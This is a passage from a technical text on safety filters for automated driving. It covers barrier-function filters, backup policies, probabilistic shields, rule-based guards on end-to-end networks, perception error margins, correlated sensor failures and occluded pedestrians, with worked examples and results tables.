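dh/dt = −v_r (1 + a / b_r).

Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the rear car's acceleration:

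a ≤ b_r (α h / v_r − 1)

The table shows this limit when both cars travel at 25 m/s, with braking rates of 5 and 8 m/s² as in the earlier example. A negative value means the rear car must brake.

| Gap | Margin h | Limit on a with α = 1 per second | Limit on a with α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 m | 36.6 m | 2.3 m/s² | 9.6 m/s² |
| 48.4 m | 25.0 m | 0 | 5.0 m/s² |
| 35.9 m | 12.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
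| 23.4 m | 0 | −5.0 m/s² | −5.0 m/s² |

If the planner proposes an acceleration below the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the limit. With α = 1, if the planner proposes holding speed at a gap of 35.9 m, the filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s², half its guaranteed braking. When steering and several other road users are involved, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the allowed action closest to the proposed one.

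The number 1/α acts like a response time. With α = 2, the rear car may keep its speed until the gap shrinks to 35.9 m, which is also the RSS distance for a response time of half a second with no acceleration during that time. A larger α lets the car follow more closely but makes it brake more abruptly when the gap shrinks.

A computer changes its commands at intervals, so real controllers need a version for discrete time. Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, give the usual one:

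h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now,

with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1 and the margin is 20 m, it must be at least 18 m at the next step and 16.2 m at the one after. If γ is 1, the whole margin may disappear in one step.

Jardali and colleagues found that no single value of γ worked well on all their simulated racetracks, because more cautious settings missed chances to overtake and less cautious ones left too little room. They trained a neural network to adjust γ during the race, which gave the highest overall success rate. The network does not control the steering or brakes and cannot change which states count as safe. However, the controller predicts that opponents will keep a constant speed, which is much less conservative than assuming they may brake at any moment.

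### A safe action must exist at the next step too

The barrier condition protects the car only if some available action satisfies it. A filter is recursively feasible if having an allowed action now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. The car-following filter above has this property because braking at b_r satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative. Many barrier functions are published without a proof of recursive feasibility.

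A simpler choice of h can allow a collision. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 14 m/s (50 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s² and chooses an action every tenth of a second. Let h be the gap between them, with γ = 0.2. The car covers 1.4 m per step, so the condition allows it to hold its speed until the gap is 7 m. But it needs 16.3 m to stop, so even with full braking from 7 m, it hits the vehicle at about 38 km/h. The filter allows each action the car takes until no available action satisfies the condition.

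A formula for the stopping distance solves this on a straight lane, but it doesn't account for a car's corners swinging out in a turn. Xu and colleagues replaced the formula with a prediction of each vehicle's positions under a backup policy, which is to brake as hard as possible to a standstill while steering along the middle of its route. The filter predicts these positions until the vehicle stops, which takes about 2.5 seconds from 50 km/h. It then applies the discrete barrier condition to the smallest margin anywhere along the prediction, called the backup value, instead of the present gap.

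In the example, the backup value is the gap minus 16.3 m. With the same γ, the filter starts to intervene at a gap of 23.3 m instead of 7 m, which leaves plenty of room to stop.

The condition is recursively feasible because the backup action always satisfies it. If the car follows its backup policy for one step, its new prediction is the remainder of the old one, and the smallest margin along the remainder cannot be lower than the smallest margin along the whole. The backup action also satisfies the conditions for every other vehicle and both lane edges at once, so these conditions can never conflict.

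The margin is also harder to enforce with several vehicles, because the margin between two cars depends on what both do. If each car checks its plan only against where the other would be while braking, both plans can pass. If neither car then brakes, together they can use up more room than either check allowed for.

Xu and colleagues divide the spare distance between two cars in advance. At each step every vehicle broadcasts its state and route, so both cars in a pair can compute the same two braking predictions and the same line separating them. Suppose the predictions come within 3 m of each other and the required clearance is 0.1 m, which leaves 2.9 m to spare. If γ, the fraction of the spare distance the cars may use, is 0.5, they have 1.45 m to share. If the approaching car gets 80 per cent of that, it may move up to 1.16 m beyond its prediction towards the line, and the other car may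 move up to 0.29 m. The cars stay at least 1.55 m apart whatever each does within its share, so they don't need to agree on their actions.

To test this, Xu and colleagues simulated ten learned driving policies that still collided often, on a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. They did 60 one-minute runs with each filter. A run lost the guarantee if, at any step, the required clearances would not have held even if every vehicle had braked.

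| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to backup per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | – |
| Condition on the present margin | 0.61 | 60 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Backup value, with the room split in half and no common line | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 14.2 ms |
| Backup policy replaces every rejected action | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
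| Backup value, with agreed shares | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

Comparing the second and last rows is the most informative, since both filters measure the cars' shapes exactly and differ mainly in how far they look ahead. Every collision with a one-step filter came after a step at which the filter had no allowed action. More vehicles also reached their exits with the full method than with no filter, because crashes held up traffic when there was no filter.

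These results mainly confirm the proof, because the simulated cars obey the same equations of motion that the filter uses for its predictions, every car is connected and cooperative, and messages arrive without delay. The simulations include no pedestrians or cyclists. The guarantee does not cover a human driver who broadcasts no route and has no backup policy, whereas reachable-set verification requires no cooperation beyond obeying traffic rules.

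In a later test, filtered vehicles replaced 1,264 drivers recorded on a German roundabout. They had no collisions and cut the median travel time by 14 per cent, but part of the gain came from ignoring right of way. The filtered vehicles were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating car if it was at least 1.4 seconds away, compared with 3.9 seconds for the human drivers. In one case the circulating car had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The filter allowed this because the specification did not require vehicles to give way.

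### Shielding by probability

Reachable sets treat a pedestrian who might step into the road in the same way as one who is already doing so. Probabilistic shielding takes account of how likely each movement is. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every next state. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, allows an action if

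P(no collision after this action) ≥ λ × P(no collision after the safest action).

Both probabilities cover a fixed number of steps and assume that the car drives as safely as possible after the action. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield more cautious.

Suppose the safest action avoids a collision with a probability of 98 per cent and λ is 0.95. The shield then allows any action that avoids a collision with a probability of at least 93.1 per cent, so the collision risk may rise from 2 per cent to as much as 6.9 per cent. A fixed threshold of 95 per cent would be stricter, but if the safest action reached only 94 per cent, no action would meet it. The relative rule always permits the safest action.

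The rule applies to each decision separately, so small risks accumulate. If every decision carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is 37 per cent. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 decisions take less than two minutes. Cano Córdoba shows that, under a probabilistic shield, the overall chance of staying safe can be arbitrarily small even when λ is very close to 1.

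The advantage of a shield is smoother driving. Cano Córdoba built one for a self-parking car, using a detailed computer model of a real vehicle and simulated pedestrians who move at random. In 20 simulated arrangements of pedestrians, he compared the shield with automatic emergency braking, which acts when the time to collision becomes too short.

| Average over 20 arrangements | Emergency braking | Shield | Both |
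|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |

The shield kept almost the same distance from pedestrians with less braking and a smoother ride. The results varied so much between arrangements that 20 arrangements are too few to determine how large the difference is. Using both systems together led to the most braking.

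The car runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and may take only actions that every shield allows. In principle, one shield could permit only acceleration and another only braking, which would leave the car with no permitted action. This did not happen in the tests, because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds, but the design does not rule it out. RSS avoids such conflicts by its choice of duties, and Xu and colleagues avoid them with a backup that satisfies every condition at once.

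Cano Córdoba also tested shields that allow for the worst case instead of the likely one. In simulated encounters at an intersection, the shields prevented every collision, even with sensor data up to 1.5 seconds old. But older data made the car brake earlier and for longer, because the other vehicle could have done more in the meantime. Rounding positions and speeds to a coarse grid also sometimes left the car in a state for which the shield had no safe action. No crash followed, but the formal guarantee no longer held.

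### Adding rules to an unchanged driving model

A filter can also check an end-to-end network if the network keeps some readable intermediate outputs. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached a rule-based guard to TransFuser v6, a network that drives from camera, lidar and radar data. They did not change any of the network's weights.

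The guard reads the objects the network detects, its overhead map of the scene, its planned path and the radar returns. Five rules turn these into limits on the throttle, brake and steering:

- Keep a stopping distance from anything solid on the planned path.
- Keep to the urban speed limit.
- Stop at red lights.
- Yield early to pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross.
- Steer less sharply at higher speeds.

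The distance rule resembles RSS, with terms for both braking distances and a delay. The red-light rule limits the car to the highest speed from which it could still stop in the distance available, √(2 × braking rate × distance). With 20 m left and braking of 6 m/s², that is 15.5 m/s, so a car travelling at 18 m/s has to slow down. The guard then picks whichever command within all five limits is closest to the network's own.

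Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair present the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training and the other changes them.

| | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
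| Unfamiliar routes: collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Unfamiliar routes: collisions with static obstacles | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Unfamiliar routes: collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes: penalties for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and static obstacles. In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road. The guard didn't need to identify the object, and braked because the radar detected something solid.

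The guarded car drove too slowly on nearly every unfamiliar route and ran out of time on 5 to 8 per cent more of them. The benchmark's driving score, which combines progress with penalties, therefore barely changed on these routes, rising from 79.5 to 80.0. On familiar routes it fell from 90.2 to 86.7, because the guard sometimes slowed a car that was already driving well. The figures for the unguarded network come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not a parallel run, so small differences mean little, but the fall in collisions is too large to dismiss for that reason.

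The remaining collisions show that this guard does not guarantee safety. It depends on perception, which can be wrong, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not prove that an allowed command will exist at the next step. In one test, the network steered into the oncoming lane, no allowed command remained, and the guard stopped the car in that lane. This avoided a collision in the test, but a real oncoming driver might not have stopped in time.

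The guard also relies on the planner more than a strict filter would. It checks for obstacles only along the network's planned path, so that it doesn't brake for every parked car. When the path bends around an obstacle, the guard narrows its search and allows the car to continue. Without this exception, the car could wait forever behind a broken-down van, but the narrower search also means that a bad path around the van gets less scrutiny.

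### When braking is the wrong response

Unnecessary braking delays the car and can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a human driver follows 20 m behind a filtered car, both travelling at 25 m/s. The driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². If the filtered car brakes at 8 m/s² for a false alarm, the driver hits it, but if it brakes at 3 m/s², the driver stops without hitting it.

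Under RSS, the driver behind would be at fault for a rear-end crash, but people in either car could still be hurt. A filter reduces this risk by correcting early and only as much as necessary. In Xu and colleagues' tests, replacing rejected actions with the full backup caused 20 times as many switches to hard braking as their own method did. Even with their method, the vehicles' typical jerk on the recorded roundabout was about four times that of the human drivers. The tests provide little evidence about rear-end crashes in ordinary traffic, because every following car was connected and had its own filter.

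Slow computing also makes a filter more cautious, since the car must allow for everything that could happen before the next check. Pek, who developed fail-safe trajectories with Althoff, noted that earlier verification methods were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per check. Xu and colleagues' filter usually needs less than 14 milliseconds, even with 50 vehicles on the roundabout, because each car considers only the neighbours it could reach before stopping. When one central computer ran the filter for all vehicles, it could not keep up with ten updates a second once there were 20 vehicles. Cano Córdoba's worst-case shields are computed in advance, so the car only has to look up the answer while driving. Computing one for the intersection took from 1.5 seconds to nearly three minutes, depending on the sensor delay.

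At higher speeds, a car can steer around some obstacles that are too close for it to stop in time. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it can accelerate sideways at the same rate, it moves 2 m to the side in 0.7 seconds while travelling 14 m forward. At 10 m/s, braking takes less distance than steering, because the car stops in 6.3 m but needs 7.1 m to move aside. These figures leave out the time it takes to turn the wheel and straighten up again.

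Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction, using 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road. Steering manoeuvres avoided the collision in 81 per cent of the combinations, compared with 45 per cent for braking alone, and the average impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h. The percentages depend on the chosen range of speeds and times, which does not reflect how often each combination occurs on real roads.

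A filter that can only brake can still be sound, because it intervenes early enough for braking to work. But if someone breaks its assumptions, for instance by pulling out of a side road without warning, the car may be too close to stop but still able to steer around them. A fail-safe trajectory can include steering, and the fifth RSS rule may require the car to steer.

Steering to avoid a collision requires free space, enough grip and a correct alarm. Arab and colleagues ran a few tests with a narrow passage beside the truck, and steering around the truck failed in all of them. With one second left before the collision, no manoeuvre avoided it once grip fell below about 30 per cent of the dry-road value. The researchers also note that swerving when there is no hazard can lead to a rear-end collision or loss of control.

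## When a neural network measures the distance

The RSS proofs assume that every car has exact measurements of the other cars' positions and speeds. A real vehicle has only estimates, which usually come from a neural network. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), co-written by engineers from Mobileye, acknowledges that RSS can ensure safe operation "if the perception is error-free". With imperfect perception, the proofs still apply if engineers can bound the errors and add that bound to the required gap.

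### Paying for measurement errors in metres

In the earlier example, two cars at 25 m/s needed a gap of 41.3 m. Suppose the perception software reports a gap of 45 m and a speed of 25 m/s for the front car, so the ego vehicle's own check shows a margin of 3.7 m. If the front car is really travelling at 24 m/s, it stops in 36.0 m instead of 39.1 m, and the required gap rises by 3.1 m to 44.4 m. If the measured range is also 2 per cent too long, the true gap is only 44.1 m, and the ego vehicle is about 0.3 m too close.

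A developer who knows that the errors never exceed these amounts can restore the guarantee by checking the rule with the front car's speed set 1 m/s lower than measured and the gap 2 per cent shorter. If the rule holds for these pessimistic values, it also holds for the true ones.

| Error in the example | Extra gap needed |
|---|---|
| Front car's speed overestimated by 1 m/s | 3.1 m |
| Front car's speed overestimated by 3 m/s | 8.8 m |
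| Range overestimated by 2% of a measured 45 m | 0.9 m |
| Range overestimated by 10% of a measured 45 m | 4.5 m |
| Ego vehicle's own speed underestimated by 1 m/s | 5.8 m |
| Response delayed by a further 0.1 s | 3.7 m |

The last row matters because many systems wait for several images before they accept a detection. Waiting 0.3 s longer than the assumed response time uses up 11 m.

Errors usually grow with distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect reasonably priced sensors to locate a vehicle 150 m away to within 10 cm, but thought an error of 10 per cent, or 15 m, achievable. They also showed that an error can be small as a percentage and still be serious. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is on the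 roadside. A position error of 5 m is under 3.5 per cent of the distance, but it can make a vehicle in the lane appear to be on the roadside, or the reverse. They therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane, not as a fraction of the distance from the car.

### An object missing from the list

A larger gap helps only with objects that the perception software reports. If the network misses a pedestrian, the checker has no position to compare with the required distance, so it doesn't test the rule for that person.

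Most misses are harmless because they are short or nothing dangerous is happening. If the software detects a slower vehicle 100 m ahead a tenth of a second late, the passengers notice nothing. A miss becomes dangerous when it lasts until the car can no longer stop in time. With the example's parameters, a car at 25 m/s needs 80.4 m to stop for a stationary object. If the network first detects the object at 60 m, and the car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car hits the object at about 51 km/h.

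Driving more slowly can protect against late detection. If fog reduces the range of reliable detection to 40 m, the same car can still stop in time from about 60 km/h. But slowing down doesn't help with an object that the network fails to recognize at any range, such as an overturned trailer unlike anything in its training data. Developers add other sensors to detect such objects.

### The RSS case for independent sensors

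Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate sensing errors that affect comfort from those that affect safety. An error that only makes the car brake slightly later than ideal affects comfort, and they allow such errors to occur with a small probability. They divide safety-critical errors into misses, where the system judges a dangerous situation to be safe, and ghosts, where it judges a safe situation to be dangerous. A ghost is a safety problem because the car may brake hard at high speed with another car close behind.

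Their target is fewer than one such error per billion hours of driving, which is too rare to confirm by test driving alone.

They propose instead to build three subsystems separately, each using a different sensing technology. Each subsystem judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority, so the system misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p per hour, independently of the others, any two miss it together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the probability that the system misses a danger is at most 3p². Ghosts add the same amount, for a total of 6p². With p at one in 100,000, the total is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

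Engineers then only need to show that each subsystem fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say requires on the order of 100,000 hours of data. That is slightly optimistic, because a subsystem with exactly this failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of running for 100,000 hours without failing. For 95 per cent confidence, it would have to run for about 300,000 hours without a failure. The argument still holds, because this is thousands of times less than a billion hours.

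The third subsystem is there to settle disagreements. With only two, a car that brakes whenever either one detects a danger rarely misses anything, but it also brakes for false detections from both. Requiring the two to agree makes false braking rare, but the car then misses any danger that either one misses.

Carmakers use versions of this design. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which computes a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel and switches to a fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more. Another channel combines data from all the sensors for comfort. Mobileye divides its perception into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem, and calculates the overall chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' chances of missing it. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that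 validating this design requires tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first.

### Whether the failures coincide

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow joint failures to be up to c times as frequent as independence would imply. The total is then 6cp². If p is one in 100,000, this total meets the target only if c is below about 1.7.

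Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula that shows how little dependence it takes to spoil the result. For two subsystems with the same small failure probability p,

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the share of one subsystem's failures that the other has too, beyond those that coincide by chance. The table uses a failure probability of one in 100,000 per hour for each subsystem.

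| Shared failures (ρ) | Probability that both fail, per hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion hours |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 900 million hours |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 400,000 hours |

If the subsystems share 1 per cent of their failures, they fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and 100 times as often as the target allows.

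The argument for independence is based on how the sensors physically work. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there, so the two would not make the same mistake. They also say that many false lidar detections would make the car slow down, which makes any later emergency stop less dangerous.

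This is plausible for weather, but sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to how they detect objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software faults, such as frozen images and delays, which corrupt data before the system combines it. If the calibration between sensors is wrong, objects appear in the wrong place even though each sensor seems to be working properly. Some objects, such as a child mostly hidden by a parked van, are hard for any sensor to detect.

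Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same recordings and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their counts let readers compare the number of objects both networks missed with the number expected if the misses were independent.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured |
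|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

At every distance, the two networks' misses coincide more often than chance would predict. The correlation is about 0.16 within 10 m and 0.40 overall. Both networks missed 37 per cent of pedestrians and 46 per cent of bicycles, compared with 23 per cent of cars.

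These figures greatly overstate how often a deployed vehicle would miss something important. The two detectors are research models, and the count includes distant and barely visible objects that pose no danger. An object also counts as missed if the network detects it but places it too inaccurately. The data do show, however, that using different sensors doesn't by itself make failures independent.

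Extrapolating from the recordings to rare failures is hard. Within 10 m, joint misses were 1.8 times as frequent as independence implies, close to the RSS limit of 1.7. But if the correlation of 0.16 persisted when each subsystem failed only once in 100,000 hours, joint failures would be about 16,000 times as frequent as independence implies. The recordings cannot show whether the ratio, the correlation, or neither would stay the same.

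Gottschalk and colleagues tested how far developers can reduce the correlation, using small networks that classified handwritten letters and tiny photographs. Pairs of networks trained on the same images had correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference, but training the two networks on separate data reduced the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. The correlation was highest on images that the networks classified with the most confidence, which is worrying because a car is least likely to treat those classifications with caution.

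They then penalized the networks during training for making the same mistakes. This reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Showing each network the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25. Real cameras and radars differ much more than two views of a digit, so their failures may be less correlated. Even so, the lowest correlations in these experiments would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten, not the factor of 10,000 in the RSS argument.

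Measuring the correlation between subsystem failures precisely enough takes as much data as assuming independence was supposed to save. To show that two subsystems fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers have to record enough hours for joint failures to appear if they are more common than that. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that even when the true correlation is zero, proving that it is low enough takes about as many tests as checking the whole system directly. The saving therefore depends on an engineering argument for independence that the smaller dataset cannot confirm.

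A vehicle with several sensors may still have no backup if one fails. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes the traditional design as combining cameras, radar and lidar into one channel, so their fields of view overlap but the subsystems are not independent. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that the detection scores of two networks trained on camera and lidar data together fell by 89 and 95 per cent when they lost the lidar data, although their cameras still worked. A system with separate channels could have continued on cameras alone.

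### Perception requirements and contracts

A developer can work backwards from the distance rule to find out what perception has to achieve. For a car that travels at up to 25 m/s with the example's parameters, the requirements might be to:

- detect every stationary vehicle in its lane from at least 80.4 m away, plus an allowance for range error;
- measure range to within 2 per cent and other vehicles' speeds to within 1 m/s;
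- report changes soon enough for the car to start braking within half a second;
- fail to do any of this no more than once in 100,000 hours.

The usual accuracy figures for neural networks are little help in checking the last requirement, because they average over single images and don't measure how often misses last too long. At ten images a second, 100,000 hours contain 3.6 billion images. A detector that misses an object in one image out of 20 would miss it ten times in a row only once in ten trillion attempts if the misses were independent, but they aren't, because successive images are nearly identical. A network that misses a pedestrian in one image is likely to miss the same person in the next.

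A perception contract expresses such requirements mathematically. It assigns to each true state, such as a gap of 44 m, a set of outputs that the perception software may produce, such as anything from 43.1 to 44.9 m. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions that a contract must meet:

- **Conformance:** in every listed environment, the software's actual output is always in the permitted set.
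- **Correctness:** whichever permitted output the controller receives, it keeps the vehicle in a set of safe states.

The contract splits the safety argument into two parts, correctness and conformance. Engineers can prove correctness with the same methods they use for any other controller. Conformance concerns the network itself, and they can only test it on data.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts to find the conditions under which an aircraft can land safely by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The method can also find conditions that may break the safety guarantee, such as a low sun. A developer could exclude these from the operational design domain.

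While driving, a car has the software's output but not the true state, so it has to use the contract to infer which true states are possible given that output. If the network reports a gap of 45 m and its errors are at most 2 per cent, the true gap is between 44.1 and 45.9 m. The car then acts as if the gap were 44.1 m, the riskiest possibility. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly describes learning an error bound for each perceived value, which the controller can use to compensate for perception errors.

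Miao and colleagues tested this approach in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. One network detected the vehicle ahead, another detected the lane markings, and the controller used the RSS formula to decide when to brake. Three roads, six weather conditions and three versions of the controller made 54 combinations. The team chose five of the weather conditions to be difficult, with fog and rain.

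| Source of the car's measurements | Safe runs out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Neural networks | 9 |
| Neural networks, with correction for the riskiest possibility | 42 |

Every run was safe when the controller used true measurements. When the same controller relied on the networks, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in all 45 runs in bad weather. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and lengthened the successful runs by only 2.8 per cent on average.

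In the 12 runs that still failed, the true state was outside the range that the car's system treated as possible. A further neural network had learned these ranges from about 5,000 examples, and on new data they contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. That is good enough to improve a weak perception system, but very far from one failure in 100,000 hours. The guarantee again depends on a network's accuracy, this time in estimating how large the other networks' errors might be.

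To cover missed detections in thick fog, a contract would have to treat the output "no vehicle ahead" as compatible with an empty road and with a vehicle at any distance where the detector might miss it. A car that acted on the riskiest of these possibilities would have to slow down whenever it detected nothing, until it could stop within the distance where detection is reliable.

### Why nobody can write down "pedestrian"

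Proving that a pedestrian detector reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one would require a mathematical definition of such images, in terms of the brightness and colour of millions of pixels. The definition would have to include people in wheelchairs, people carrying mattresses and people visible only as a pair of legs below a van door, but exclude statues and people on posters. Any formula that sorted all possible images correctly would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the developer could use it instead of the network.

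Developers therefore define pedestrians by example, using images that people have labelled. They can measure how often the network agrees with the labels, but only on those images, whereas a formula for the gap covers every possible pair of positions. Miao and colleagues identify the lack of specifications as the main reason safety analysis is hard for systems with learned perception.

It is possible to prove mathematical properties of a neural network when its inputs have a clear meaning. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the tool Reluplex to prove properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers as inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft. The engineers could therefore state a property as simple conditions on those numbers, which they could not do with pixels.

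For image networks, researchers often prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take one image and prove that the network's answer stays the same however the pixels change within a stated limit, for example if each becomes up to 1 per cent brighter or darker. This rules out some failures caused by tiny changes, but only for small variations on that one image. It also doesn't establish that the answer is correct. A network that misses a cyclist in the original image can still be locally robust if it also misses the cyclist in every copy altered within the limit.

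Small changes in brightness are easy to describe mathematically. Fog, dirt on the lens or a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing are much harder, because a proof needs a formula for every image they could produce. Perception contracts avoid some of this difficulty by referring to the true distance instead of the pixels. Miao and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers took this approach with a camera-based lane-keeping system, using program analysis to prove that the car would stay in its lane if the perception errors stayed within the contract. The researchers still had to test whether the errors stayed within it, because no one had a complete mathematical model of how roads and weather turn into camera images.

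### Pedestrians hidden behind a parked truck

Even perfect perception cannot detect someone behind a truck. RSS lets the driver assume that nobody hidden there will suddenly run out.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, replace this assumption with a probability. Their specification for an intersection with a blocked view is

P(distance to every pedestrian ≥ d_min throughout the next T seconds) ≥ 1 − ε,

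where d_min is here a fixed minimum distance and ε is the risk the designer accepts.

To estimate the probability, they simulate the crossing many times from each combination of position and speed. The simulated car keeps its speed until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes. The share of runs without a collision is the safety probability for that starting position and speed, which the car looks up while driving.

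The controller then treats the probability like the margin in a control barrier function. Wang and colleagues set the rate to 0.2. With an accepted risk of 10 per cent, a safety probability of 95 per cent may fall by at most 1 percentage point per second. If the probability is 85 per cent, the car must choose an acceleration that raises it by at least 1 percentage point per second. Wang and colleagues prove that the specification holds if the car starts with a high enough probability and satisfies this condition at every step. They assume that a suitable acceleration exists. Other filters need recursive feasibility to guarantee this.

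They tested the method in CARLA with a truck parked beside an intersection. Pedestrians came out from behind the truck at random times and crossed at 1 m/s. The team compared six controllers at five combinations of starting distance and speed, with 50 trials for each. The table averages the results over the five combinations.

| Controller | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
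| Constant speed, with braking when a pedestrian is visible | 80% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving model | 63% | 22.6 s |
| Probability-based method | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Planned stop at every crossing | 96% | 29.9 s |
| Planning for the farthest a hidden pedestrian could move | 89% | 33.6 s |
| Braking whenever any risk exists | 99% | 37.7 s |

The probability-based method was as safe as a method that braked for any risk at all, and it took little more than half the time. The car slowed well before the intersection, then sped up once it had passed a critical point, because clearing the crossing quickly had become safer than lingering.

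TransFuser did badly even though its sensors included lidar. It slowed down for trees and street lights but still hit pedestrians. Wang and colleagues used the published model without retraining it, and they suspect that the intersection differed too much from its training data. More generally, they say, a network cannot learn to associate a danger with the right response if the danger is invisible in the training images.

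The method that planned for the farthest a hidden pedestrian could move should have prevented every collision, but it failed in 11 per cent of trials because its model of the car's motion was slightly inaccurate. A worst-case guarantee can therefore fail because of an error unrelated to the pedestrian.

The accepted risks in these tests were 5 and 10 per cent per crossing, which would be intolerable on a real road. The trials are also too few to support a much stricter claim. If a controller completes 50 trials without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million collision-free trials.

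The result also depends on the controller knowing how often pedestrians appear and how fast they move. Wang and colleagues gave the controller the same distribution of arrival times that the simulator used. When they changed the distribution, the car drove differently, as it should. On a real street, a developer would have to estimate these numbers for each place and time of day, and a model that assumes everyone walks at 1 m/s doesn't cover a child who runs out at 3 m/s.

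## Statistical margins for learned prediction and planning

In the reachability example, the car ahead could be anywhere on a 48.5 m stretch of road after three seconds. Most drivers keep a similar speed, so a planner that avoids the whole stretch gives up a lot of road to guard against rare movements. Among pedestrians, it may find no path at all, a failure roboticists call the robot freezing problem. Developers therefore train neural networks on recorded traffic to predict where each road user will probably go. The vehicle then avoids the predicted position plus a margin for error.

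A margin based on learned prediction gives a weaker guarantee than RSS or reachable-set verification, which rule out a collision as long as everyone stays within stated limits. A driver can brake well within those limits and still end up outside the learned margin. The developer can only impose a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation during the drive at an accepted risk, δ. Wang and colleagues used one for blocked intersections, where they knew how their simulated pedestrians behaved. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner generally cannot solve the constraint exactly in real traffic, because nobody knows the distribution of what people will do. Conformal prediction does not require knowing that distribution. It uses a model's past errors to calculate an error bound with a chosen coverage rate.

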